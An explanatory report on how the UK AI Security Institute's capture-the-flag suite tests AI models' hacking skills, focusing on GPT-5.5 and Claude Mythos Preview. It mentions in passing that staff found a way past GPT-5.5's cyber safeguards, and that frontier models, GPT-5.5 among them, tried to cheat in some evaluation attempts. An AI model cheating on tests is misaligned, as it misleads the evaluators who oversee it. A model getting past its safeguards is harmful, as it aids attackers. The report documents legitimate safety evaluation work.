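# The UK AI Security Institute's 95-task capture-the-flag suite and its test of GPT-5.5

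## What is a capture-the-flag test, and why does the UK government give it to AI models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking skills with a private suite of short, self-contained security challenges called capture-the-flag tasks. The suite had 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty when the institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 succeeded in an average of 71.4% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's news article *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

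### A hidden string and a program that checks for it

In a capture-the-flag task, the player has to find a hidden string of text, called the flag, in a target system. Most of the work is finding a weakness in the system that lets the player reach the flag.

Suppose someone builds a website for an imaginary village library and runs it on an isolated computer. On a page that only staff can see, the builder puts a nonsense string, "heron-teapot-4417", which is the flag. The builder also leaves one mistake in how the site checks who is staff. The player gets the site's address and an instruction to find the flag and submit it, but isn't told where the mistake is or what kind it is. A small program compares the player's answer with the flag, and the player solves the task if the two match exactly.

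Nobody would guess "heron-teapot-4417", so submitting it is good evidence that the player reached the staff page. No one has to judge how well the player did, because grading is "just string match", as Ghanem (2025) put it in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's cyber testing.

Other kinds of test are much harder to mark consistently than capture-the-flag, where graders cannot disagree about whether a flag is correct. In May 2024 AISI published results for five language models that covered chemistry and biology as well as hacking. The science questions were open-ended, so the institute had another AI model grade the answers and compared its marks with those of human experts. The grading model and the experts sometimes disagreed about what counted as a partly correct answer. Their agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more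 than chance would produce. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.8.

The drawback is that a flag gives no partial credit, so an agent that almost reaches the staff page scores the same as one that never gets past the front page. Ghanem described several remedies: breaking a task into checkpoints, reading the logs of a run, or having an automatic grader summarise where the agents got stuck, which helps when there are hundreds or thousands of runs.

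### The institute and the two models

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it took its present name. According to its home page, it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has over 100 technical staff, and has a mission to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

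AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the institute as a "secondary check" on the companies that make AI and states that it is not a regulator. The institute does not certify any system as safe, and companies decide whether to release their models. The same document says the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that no one can manipulate the results.

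Cyber-attack was one of the two kinds of misuse the institute chose to test for at the start, along with chemical and biological harm. The worry was that a model might coach someone through an attack they could not otherwise carry out, or that an attacker might have a model carry out the attack on its own. Companies test their own models for this, but they have an interest in the result. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues for an outside tester for that reason, and adds that a state body can bring national security knowledge that a private one may lack.

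Another reason to test general-purpose models is that they seem to gain hacking skill whether or not a company sets out to train it. The Decoder reported that the institute regards the recent gains as largely a by-product of models getting better at reasoning, programming and working on their own. GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose model. OpenAI presents it as suited to "complex, real-world work", and anyone could use it in ChatGPT by the time the institute's results came out.

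Claude Mythos Preview had a much narrower release than GPT-5.5. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave only about 40 organisations access, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. The institute's results for GPT-5.5 appeared 23 days after the announcement. However, OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and reserved versions with fewer safeguards for vetted defenders, so not every user could use the model's full hacking ability.

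### How a model plays

A model of this kind is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or load a web page by itself, so it does poorly at capture the flag. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a memory of what it has done. An agent is a model in a scaffold that can take a series of steps towards a goal.

The institute and its American counterpart described such an arrangement when they tested OpenAI's o1 model together in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the available tools and a record of every step so far. The model answers with text, which the scaffold turns into a command and runs on a sealed-off virtual computer. The scaffold then adds the output to the record and sends it back to the model, and this repeats until the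 agent completes the task or uses up its allowance. In the library example, an early step might be loading the front page and reading it. The tools for o1 included a command line, a way to run Python programs and, for cyber tasks only, software for taking compiled programs apart.

Models process text in tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word or part of one. Processing tokens costs money and takes computing time, so the institute sets a token budget, the most text that a model may process in one attempt, or independent run at a task. An attempt ends when the model succeeds, fails or uses up the budget. A model's output is partly random, so the same agent can find a flag on one attempt and miss it on the next. The institute therefore runs each task several times and averages the results.

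A score always depends on both the model and its scaffold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that when institute staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, even though the model itself had not changed.

Each task in the suite has one flag and tests a particular skill against one target or a small group of them. A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine such skills. It is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps, and something learned on one machine may matter only much later on another. The institute's range called The Last Ones imitates a company network with around 20 machines. An agent must complete 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both solved most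 of the expert-tier tasks they tried, but GPT-5.5 completed the whole range in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10.

### From expert opinion to flags to networks

The institute's first cyber work did not use capture-the-flag tests. Before the 2023 summit, specialists at the security company Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks and compared how language models and experts performed on each. They concluded that there might be a limited number of tasks on which the models of the time could make a novice more capable. This conclusion was a professional judgement, and the institute acknowledged when it described the project that there was no comparison group of people working without a model.

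Ghanem recalled that graded questions and answers were the usual way to evaluate a model in 2023, but the institute decided early on to skip them. This was partly because companies gave it access to new models for only a short period before release, and automatic tests made the most of that time. The institute first commissioned its own capture-the-flag tasks and later adapted public ones. Competition results show how hard the public tasks are, because so many people have tried them. But players also often publish their solutions, which may be in a model's training data.

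For its May 2024 results, the institute gave models 83 public problems written for high-school students and 12 written for university students. To check for memorised answers, it added 10 private problems that it knew could not be in the training data. (The 95 public problems are a different collection from the 2026 suite, which also has 95 tasks.) A model passed a problem if it solved it in any of three tries. The best models solved more than half of the high-school problems. On the university problems, they sometimes worked out what a compiled program did but made no other progress. The models did about as well on the private problems as on the public ones, which suggests that they had not simply memorised answers.

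By the o1 test seven months later, the collection had grown to 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and experts had sorted them into four difficulty levels. At the second level, called apprentice, o1 solved 46% of the tasks, the same as the best of the older models tested beside it. At the easiest level it solved 79%, compared with 90% for the best older model. US AISI and UK AISI reported that the early version of o1 they tested had trouble using its tools, so the setup may account for part of that gap.

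According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the leading models in late 2023 succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice tasks. In 2025 the best succeeded about 50% of the time. This figure and o1's 46% measure different things, so the small gap between them doesn't show how much models improved. The 50% is an average over all attempts, which is a much stricter standard than the one used for o1, where a task counted as solved if any one of ten attempts worked.

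Expert tasks are the hardest and typically require more than ten years of human experience. No model could complete one before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. About a year later, the two leading models solved roughly seven in ten.

By then, the institute had already started to look beyond capture-the-flag tasks. In his talk, published in February 2025, Ghanem listed what these tasks typically leave out. Most run only on Linux, though companies also depend on Windows. They have only a few machines, which can usually all connect to one another, and few false trails. Hardly any include the monitoring that would catch a clumsy intruder. Ghanem said each of these gaps could be fixed, but most of the institute's new commissions were for ranges instead. The models found early ranges difficult. In one with nine flags, the 2025 models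 increasingly captured the easiest of the first three but seldom captured the other two.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested the two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a range whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. GPT-5.5 is therefore no longer among the strongest models, and its results on the 95 tasks are best read as a measure of what the strongest models could do in the spring of 2026.

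### Who uses the results

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their networks, is the most direct user. It helped review the security design of Zero Energy and responded to the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. Haigh urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to take old systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh conceded that none of this advice was new, but the test results made it more urgent.

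Other parts of government have treated the findings as a warning and as a reason to try the models for defence. In April 2026, ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI and cyber-attacks. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* links the letter to the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. In a pilot described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine public bodies worked with institute and NCSC specialists and used AI to search the government's own published code for flaws. They made 407 findings in a month, using £13,000 worth of tokens. Some of the flaws were already known, others were new, and the teams fixed every critical one.

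AI developers get the results too, sometimes before anyone else. The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings on o1 before its release. For GPT-5.5, the institute also tested the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model's hacking skills. The Decoder reported that institute staff took six hours to develop a method that got past those safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then made several changes, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming whether the final version worked.

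## How are the 95 tasks divided by difficulty?

Each task in the suite belongs to one of four tiers, based on how much experience a person would need to solve it. The lower two tiers, technical non-expert and apprentice, contain the basic tasks, while the upper two, practitioner and expert, contain the advanced ones. The institute described the tiers in July 2026 in a footnote to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post comparing models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. The footnote also gives the only known breakdown of tasks by tier, which covers 70 tasks rather than the full 95.

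| Tier | Experience needed | Examples of people at this level | Tasks among the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little or no security knowledge | Data analyst, engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in security | Less skilled hacker for hire, opportunistic criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | Ransomware developer, analyst who watches a network for attacks | 19 |
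| Expert | 10 years or more | Veteran who knows several areas of attack and defence in depth | 8 |

The examples come from the glossary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which has its fullest published descriptions of the tiers. The years of experience are only a guide, and someone who specialises in one area can count as a practitioner without a set number of them. An apprentice should have at least university-level knowledge of security.

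The trends report gives conflicting experience levels for apprentices, with under one year in its executive summary and one to three years in its glossary. The under-one-year figure is probably a mistake, because the institute used one to three years in both its December 2024 test of o1 and the July 2026 post.

### How a task gets its tier

US AISI and UK AISI described the rating process in their o1 report. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed a level for it, and a security researcher at the institute then adjusted the levels to make them consistent across the collection. Reviewers could also look at competition results for the 15 public tasks, but the levels of the 32 private ones were based only on expert opinion.

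The scale in that report ran from 0 to 6, with "expert" at level 4. Levels 5 and 6 represented the skills of moderately and well-resourced nation states. The institute had no tasks at those levels and considered them inherently difficult to test automatically, because states put so much skill and money into their operations. Expert tasks are therefore the hardest in the suite, but they are some way below the hardest hacking that people do.

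Reviewers in 2024 also rated each task's difficulty separately for every skill it tested. One task, escaping from a restricted area of a computer, was at apprentice level for exploiting a weakness but at non-expert level for networking. The institute seems to have simplified this since. The four counts in the July 2026 footnote add up to 70, so each task now has a single tier. It isn't clear from the footnote how the institute picks the tier for a task that needs several skills.

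Readers can also infer too much from the job titles. In the o1 report, the institutes warned that a task was not guaranteed to resemble the real work of people at its level. Solving an apprentice task normally takes an apprentice's skill, but it is much less than doing an apprentice's job.

### 70, 71, 95 or 96 tasks

The full suite had 95 tasks when the institute tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July it had 96. The July post doesn't explain whether the institute added one task or made several additions and removals.

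The institute compares new models with older ones on the 70-task subset. If it always used the latest version of the suite, a change in the tasks could look like a change in the models. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts on the 70 tasks but only 20% on the other 26. Its average over all 96 would be about 64%, so it would appear much weaker than an equally good model tested only on the 70.

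On the subset, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well in all four tiers as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI then repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks, with a token budget 20 times as large, and matched the open models with the same closed ones. The choice of tasks therefore made little difference, at least for this comparison.

An overall average on the subset depends heavily on the basic tasks, which make up 43 of the 70. A model that solved every basic task and no advanced ones would score 61%. Results for each tier are more informative, but the subset has so few expert tasks that each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of its tier's average, compared with four for an apprentice task.

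The subset's proportions are a poor basis for guessing how the 95 tasks divide, because the full suite may have a different balance. The expert-tier success rates reported in the GPT-5.5 test are consistent with a total of about 21 expert tasks, if each model had five attempts at each task.

Two other publications from the institute's researchers use 71 capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) examined the records of nine models on 71 private tasks that ranged from novice to expert. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used results from ten models on 71 tasks. Both papers may well use the same 71 tasks, and the July subset may be that collection with one task removed, but the task counts alone don't prove either.

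The collection has become harder as it has grown. Most of the 47 tasks in the o1 test were basic, few were at practitioner level and only two at expert level. The 70-task subset has 27 advanced tasks, eight of them at expert level.

AISI often reports basic and advanced tasks separately. For Claude Mythos Preview, it charted basic-task results for models going back to November 2022, but advanced-task results only for models since August 2025. It also allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on the advanced tasks and 2.5 million on the basic ones. A drop in a model's score from the apprentice tier to the practitioner tier therefore understates how much harder the practitioner tasks are, because the model could use 20 times as many tokens on them.

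### The skills that the tasks test

Digital Watch and the institute's July post give the same main skills for the suite:

- Vulnerability research means looking for mistakes in a program that an attacker could use, and exploitation means using one to make the program do something it shouldn't.
- Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without having the code its author wrote.
- Web exploitation means finding and using weaknesses in websites and the servers behind them. The task with the village library's staff page would belong here.
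- Cryptography tasks involve weaknesses in the methods that keep data secret, or in the way someone has applied them.

Both lists are examples and may be incomplete. Neither includes the number of tasks for each skill, so a reader can't tell whether, for example, the expert tier is mostly reverse engineering.

UK AISI's 2024 plans were broader, covering nine skill areas that it listed with US AISI. These included social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and knowledge of the systems that run critical national infrastructure. UK AISI had no automated tests for either at the time, and only two of its tasks involved writing or using malicious code. A year later, the trends report listed malware development among the skills its cyber tests covered.

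A task's tier reflects how much experience it calls for, but many tasks need more than one skill, so a failed attempt does not show which skill the model lacked. In the o1 test, nearly every task that required skill with operating systems also required another skill. A model could understand the operating system well and still fail because it couldn't exploit the weakness it found there.

### Where the basic tasks come from

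The origin of the basic tasks matters because a model may have seen the solutions to public competition problems in training.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI evaluation from February 2026 that used public challenges for high-school and university students. It cites a report called *Advanced AI Evaluations: Cyber Capabilities Update*, but the reference leads only to AISI's home page, and AISI's blog lists no post with that title. The blog does list *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*, from May 2024, which closely fits the paper's description of the challenges. For that post, AISI took its high-school problems from picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University, and its university problems from CSAW, run by New York University.

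Other details in the description fit later work. Macaulay and colleagues mention that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. The institute reported this in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also mentions an internal estimate made in February 2026. Macaulay and colleagues most likely combined the 2024 task sets with findings from 2026, so their description is weak evidence that the current suite contains school problems.

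The o1 report is two years old, but it is a better guide to where the basic tasks came from. Of its 47 tasks, 15 were public. All 15 were based on CSAW, and the picoCTF problems no longer appeared. Specialists inside and outside the institute had written the other 32. Most of the 47 tasks were basic, so these specialists must have written many of the basic ones.

By October 2025 the institute was calling its 71 tasks a private suite. That could mean that it had dropped the CSAW tasks, or only that it does not release the collection, which might still include adapted versions of public problems. Its 2026 posts on Mythos Preview, time horizons and open-weight models do not clarify which is correct. The evidence suggests only that many of the basic tasks were probably written for the institute and that some may have begun as university competition problems.

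### Experience, hours and difficulty for a machine

A tier label shows what kind of person could solve a task, but not how long the work would take. A task that requires more skill doesn't always take longer.

Two more hypothetical tasks are set in the village library. In the loan-records task, the flag is a single line in 40,000 badly scanned pages, and the player has to clean up each batch of pages before searching it. A data analyst with no knowledge of security could do this, but it might take two days. In the cipher task, the flag is in a short file that the builder has scrambled with a method of their own invention. A cryptographer with 15 years' experience recognises a subtle mathematical flaw in the method and finds the flag in half an hour, while the data analyst could study the file for a month without finding the flag.

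The loan-records task belongs in the technical non-expert tier and the cipher task in the expert tier, even though the loan-records task takes about 30 times as many working hours. The institute therefore separately estimates how long each task would take a security expert.

Neither measure shows how difficult a task is for a machine. A model can read thousands of pages without getting bored, so the loan-records task might be easy for it. The cipher task could also be easy if researchers have written about the same flaw, but very hard otherwise. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

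In the o1 test, for example, the American institute ran o1 on Cybench alongside the UK institute's tasks. Cybench is a set of 40 public competition challenges that records how long the first human team took to solve each one. One cryptography challenge had taken the first team 42 minutes, and o1 solved it in all ten attempts. Another had taken 29 minutes, and neither o1 nor any of the four models tested beside it ever solved it.

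Competitions offer more examples. Macaulay and colleagues report that models are unexpectedly good at attacking web browsers, which is among the hardest things human players do. They attribute this to the large amount of published browser security research that becomes training material for models. They also found that larger challenges tend to wear out human players without slowing a model much. At a competition called Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Two of the other three would not need ten years of security experience, but they required a player to operate a physical games console and to persuade the organisers in person.

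The kinds of tasks that are difficult for models also change over time, while a task's tier can stay the same. Cryptography was the hardest category for the models that the institute tested in May 2024. By 2026, Macaulay and colleagues were describing it as the first of the three categories they studied that AI could solve, except for the most mathematically original problems.

GPT-5.5's results on the suite also show that human and machine difficulty differ. AISI estimates that six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. In its tests, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once the token limit was removed. Yet the model failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-tier tasks, and nearly all of those failures were probably on tasks that would take a human expert less than eight hours.

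## Who built the advanced tasks, and what do they test?

The institute built its practitioner and expert tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder. It is not publicly known which tasks each company wrote, how many each wrote, or whether institute staff wrote some of the advanced tasks alone.

### Two companies and their contracts

Most public information about Crystal Peak Security comes from government contracts. Contracts Finder (2024), a British government website that lists public contracts, gives the company an address in Washington state and classes it as a small or medium-sized business. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department, hired it in December 2023 for "Cyber and Safeguards Evaluations Services". The work ran from January to March 2024 and cost £183,675 after an extension.

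The title of BidStats' copy of the notice, *AISI - Cyber Operations and Reverse Engineering Automation* (2024), links the contract to the institute. The department chose Crystal Peak without a competition because only that company could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons", according to Find Tender's *Cyber Operations and Reverse Engineering Automation* (2024). The notice does not specify those reasons.

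Few of the expert tasks probably came from this contract. It ended in March 2024, and nine months later the collection the institute used to test o1 still had only two expert tasks. Crystal Peak may have built most of its expert tasks later, under contracts that are harder to trace.

Irregular is better known and specialises in testing how well AI models can attack computer systems. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that use its tests on their own models. Its government contracts are under its other name, Pattern Labs. The first, which Contracts Finder published in February 2024, paid £293,151 for about three months of cyber evaluation and advice at the institute. The second was worth £459,000 and ran from September 2024 to June 2025. Contracts Finder lists its main requirements as a plan for a comprehensive suite of evaluations,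 an argument for why it was comprehensive, and the design of the evaluations.

Irregular has worked both for the institute and with the companies whose models the institute tests. There is no public evidence that this affected GPT-5.5's results. But if Irregular's tasks for the institute resemble the ones it gives OpenAI, OpenAI would be unusually familiar with that style of problem.

None of these contract notices mentions capture-the-flag tasks, but the notices for two contracts with other suppliers do. In 2024 the department hired a company listed as Grey Swan Security, probably the AI security firm Gray Swan, for about £440,000. The work included "structured non-public capture-the-flag scenarios", according to BidStats' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* (2024). Contracts Finder (2025) records the other contract, worth £545,000, for designing and building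 capture-the-flag tests between December 2024 and September 2025. It lists the supplier as "Rethinks Priorities", presumably the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

The institute also recruits people to write such tasks. Its advertisement for a *Cybersecurity Engineer* allots 60% of the role to designing and developing evaluations, including capture-the-flag challenges. Any of these suppliers or employees could have written tasks now in the suite. The contracts don't show who wrote the basic tasks and who wrote the advanced ones.

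### Four skills in the advanced tasks

The Decoder lists four skills for the advanced tasks: reverse engineering, developing exploits for various memory flaws, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. It doesn't mention web exploitation, which Digital Watch includes for the suite as a whole. Either the advanced tasks don't test it or The Decoder's list is incomplete.

**Reverse engineering** is working out what a program does from its machine instructions. Programmers usually write software in a language that people can read, and a tool translates it into these instructions, often discarding the names and comments that explained what each part was for. If the village library's loan system came from a company that has since closed, a reverse engineer could work out how the system stores its records and whether it is safe to keep using. Security teams do the same with commercial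 software they have to rely on and with suspicious programs they find on their networks. The work is hard because each instruction does very little, and a program's purpose only becomes clear once someone understands how thousands of instructions fit together.

Secondhand accounts of the GPT-5.5 results describe one such task, a reverse-engineering puzzle that took a human expert about 12 hours and that GPT-5.5 solved about 70 times as fast, in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, for $1.73. Still, one puzzle is weak evidence about the other advanced tasks, especially if the institute chose it because the result was striking. Another expert might have needed much more or less than 12 hours.

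**Exploit development for memory flaws.** A running program keeps its data in memory, and in some programming languages the programmer has to track which parts of memory are in use and how much each can hold. A mistake can let the program read or overwrite data it shouldn't. An exploit uses that mistake to give an attacker something they want, such as control of the program.

Software makers and security researchers develop exploits to find out how urgent a flaw is, since a flaw that gives an attacker control matters more than one that only causes a crash. Researchers also look for memory flaws to get them fixed. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes finding one in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code, and working with the maintainers on a fix. Exploits are hard to develop because modern systems have several layers of protection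 against them, and an exploit that is almost right usually just crashes the program.

**Attacks on cryptography.** *AICrypto*, a collection of 150 cryptography challenges from hacking competitions, gives a good idea of what these tasks involve. The player must recover the original text of a scrambled message, which is typically the flag. The weakness may be in the mathematics of the method or in the program that applies it, according to *AICrypto* (2025). Cryptographers attack new methods in the same way before anyone relies on them, and auditors check whether companies have applied established methods correctly. A memory flaw may cause a crash, but a badly scrambled message often looks as random as a well scrambled one, so the player may have little to go on except the mathematics.

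**Unpacking obfuscated malware.** Criminals often compress or scramble malicious programs so that antivirus software won't recognise them and analysts can't read them. Unpacking recovers the original program. Antivirus companies need this to recognise the next copy, and people cleaning up after a break-in need it to find out what the intruder's program did. It is a form of reverse engineering, made harder because the malware's author tried to mislead analysts. Of the four skills, this is the most useful to defenders, because attackers already have a readable copy of their own malware.

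### Irregular's own tasks and the SOLVE score

Irregular has published much more about its own tests than about its work for the institute. One set of its own tests, called Atomic Tasks, is separate from the institute's suite, but it is not public whether the two share any tasks.

Each Atomic Task tests a basic skill, such as analysing a cryptographic method or the rules two programs use to exchange messages. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that leading experts write the tasks, and that the company keeps the designs private and avoids overlap with public challenges so that models can't rely on memorised patterns. Leading models' average success rate on the hard tasks was near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular used different models and scaffolds over that period, so better models were probably only part of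 the reason for the rise.

Irregular rates the difficulty of tasks with a scoring system called SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities and Exploits). Anthropic has also adopted it, according to Irregular's account of testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A common alternative, used by Cybench, is to measure how long the first team took to solve the task in a competition. But Irregular points out in *Introducing SOLVE* that running a competition for every new task is expensive, and that the times partly reflect when a team chose to start or its time zone.

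A SOLVE score comes from someone who already knows the solution. That person judges four things, each of which gets a score from 0 to 10:

- how hard the code is to read and understand
- how hard the flaw is to find
- how hard it is to develop a working exploit
- how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires

The overall score stays close to the highest of the four. Suppose the library website's code is short and clear (2), the exploit is simple to write (2) and no specialist knowledge is needed (1), but the one mistake is very well hidden (8). The average would be 3.25, an easy rating, but the SOLVE score would be close to 8 because a player who can't find the mistake can't benefit from the other parts being simple.

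Irregular labels challenges that score below 4 as easy, 4 to 6.9 as medium, 7 to 8.9 as hard, and anything higher as expert. These labels don't match the institute's tiers. By Irregular's definitions, an expert researcher can solve a hard challenge, while an expert challenge usually requires top skills. The 60% on Irregular's hard tasks therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's result on the institute's expert tier.

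Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% in the time to the first solution, both on a logarithmic scale. This is good agreement for a method that doesn't require holding a competition. But 16 challenges is a small sample, and Irregular picked them to cover a wide range of difficulty, which makes a strong correlation easier to get.

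The published version of SOLVE covers challenges where the player can see the code and has to find and exploit a flaw. It does not properly cover reverse engineering, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who hopes to apply it to the institute's suite. Irregular scored reverse-engineering challenges anyway, giving the flaw-finding part a zero, and some results were odd. Unpacking malware has the same problem, so this version suits only two of the four skills that The Decoder lists. There is no public evidence that the institute uses SOLVE.

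### The argument over secrecy

The best reason to keep the tasks secret is that models may otherwise learn the answers. Contaminated training data has already affected public tests. Irregular notes on its chart of Cybench results that some older models' scores had to be lowered because of it. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* warns that a test can end up measuring how well developers have prepared a model for it. CrowdStrike sells security products and uses the point to argue for tests based on data like its own, but Irregular shares the concern. *AICrypto* tries to limit the problem by taking 137 of its 150 challenges from 2023 or later, though this helps less with each new generation of models.

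Keeping tasks secret takes some effort. In a 2025 contract for cyber ranges, the institute told suppliers not to test the details of their tasks on "any model with logging", according to Contracts Finder (2025). A service with logging records what its users send, and those records could later end up in training data. The contract was for ranges, so it doesn't show what rules applied to the suite. The institute's own tests also create some risk, because testing a closed model usually means sending the task to computers that its developer controls, and the developer could then train on it.

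The risk of people copying the solutions for misuse is a weaker reason for secrecy, because the flaws are usually in made-up programs and solutions to many similar problems are already public. A more serious worry is that someone could use dozens of published advanced tasks to train a more capable hacking model. Because a program can check each flag, a developer could have a model attempt the tasks thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked.

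Because the tasks are secret, outsiders have to trust the institute's work. They can't check whether a task has an unintended shortcut to the flag, whether a fault makes it impossible to solve, or whether it belongs in the expert tier. Tier placement is partly a matter of opinion. Irregular acknowledges that different experts may give the same flaw different SOLVE scores, and experts could also disagree about the institute's tiers.

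Some of these checks can happen in private. The 2025 range contract required suppliers to provide a working solution to every task. A working solution proves that the task is solvable, but it can't rule out a shortcut that the supplier missed, and outsiders can't see the result of the check.

Another option is to use tests with no answer to leak. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test in which models attack real systems where nobody has planted a flaw. But a model that succeeds has found a weakness in software that people may be using, so publishing the details is more dangerous than publishing the solution to an artificial puzzle.

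As a compromise, the institute could publish an occasional task after removing it from the suite. Irregular has said it will explain one of its private challenges in full and release only overall results for the rest. The institute could also disclose how many of the 95 tasks test each skill and how many each company wrote, without revealing any flags. When it tested o1 in 2024, it published the sources and difficulty levels of its 47 tasks, and publishing those details for the current suite would be just as safe.

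## How is a model run and scored on the tasks?

A model's score on the suite depends partly on its token budget. In the Claude Mythos Preview test, AISI made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the basic tasks and 50 million on the advanced ones.

Mythos Preview succeeded in about 93% of its attempts at practitioner tasks, while The Decoder reported a success rate of about 85% on the easier apprentice tasks. The larger budget probably explains why it did better on the practitioner tasks.

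### One attempt from start to finish

An attempt starts when the scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. Each task has a defined scope and rules, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In the village library task, for example, the agent may attack the website but not the program that checks the flag.

Nobody helps the agent while it works. McFadyen and colleagues, who analysed results from 71 of the institute's tasks, say that models received feedback on whether they had solved a task, but not on partial progress. An agent that misread a digit and submitted "heron-teapot-4477" would get feedback that the task was still unsolved, and could apparently go back and check. Guessing still isn't worthwhile, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right answer.

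The token budget covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. The scaffold resends the record of the attempt at every step, so the model reads the same text many times. If the record averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 2.5 million lasts about 25 steps and one of 50 million lasts about 500. McFadyen and colleagues similarly estimated that 250 steps on a software engineering test used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step.

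A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. The smallest window in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment was 200,000 tokens. An agent with a budget of 50 million tokens would fill that long before it used up its budget, so the scaffold uses context compaction. When the record gets too long, the model summarizes the earlier steps, and the scaffold replaces them with the summary. In the main experiment this happened at 130,000 tokens. The institute also used compaction on its cyber tasks, but the threshold there isn't public.

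Compaction allows very long attempts, but the agent may lose details. In the library task, a summary might list the pages the agent had tried and its current theory about how the site recognises staff. If the summary left out an odd error message that later turned out to matter, the agent would have to come across it again.

Before publishing scores, AISI staff review transcripts to check that cheating, such as finding a solution online, hasn't inflated the results. In one study, AISI also used an automated monitor to look for cheating on a larger scale, and every model, including GPT-5.5, tried to cheat in some attempts. To AISI's knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results. But it didn't have full access to GPT-5.5's reasoning in the study, so reviewers had less evidence than they had for some other models.

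### Averages, and the settings for GPT-5.5

Suppose the suite had only three tasks, and a model attempted each one five times. It found the flag five times on the first task, three times on the second and once on the third. Its success rates would be 100%, 60% and 20%, and its overall score would be their average, 60%. Each task counts equally, however long it takes.

AISI's 2025 trends report describes the same calculation with ten attempts per task. On the basic tasks, AISI switched from ten attempts to five starting with GPT-5. Five attempts cost half as much, but each task's success rate can then only be a multiple of 20%.

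The average is also known as pass@1, because it estimates the chance that one attempt will succeed. A more generous measure, pass@5, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. The model in the example has a pass@5 of 100%. OpenAI gives both measures for GPT-5.5 on the expert tasks in its system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The pass@1 score was 66.7% and the pass@5 score was 90.5%, so GPT-5.5 could solve most of the expert tasks but not reliably. (The 71.4% in press reports is a later pass@1 figure.)

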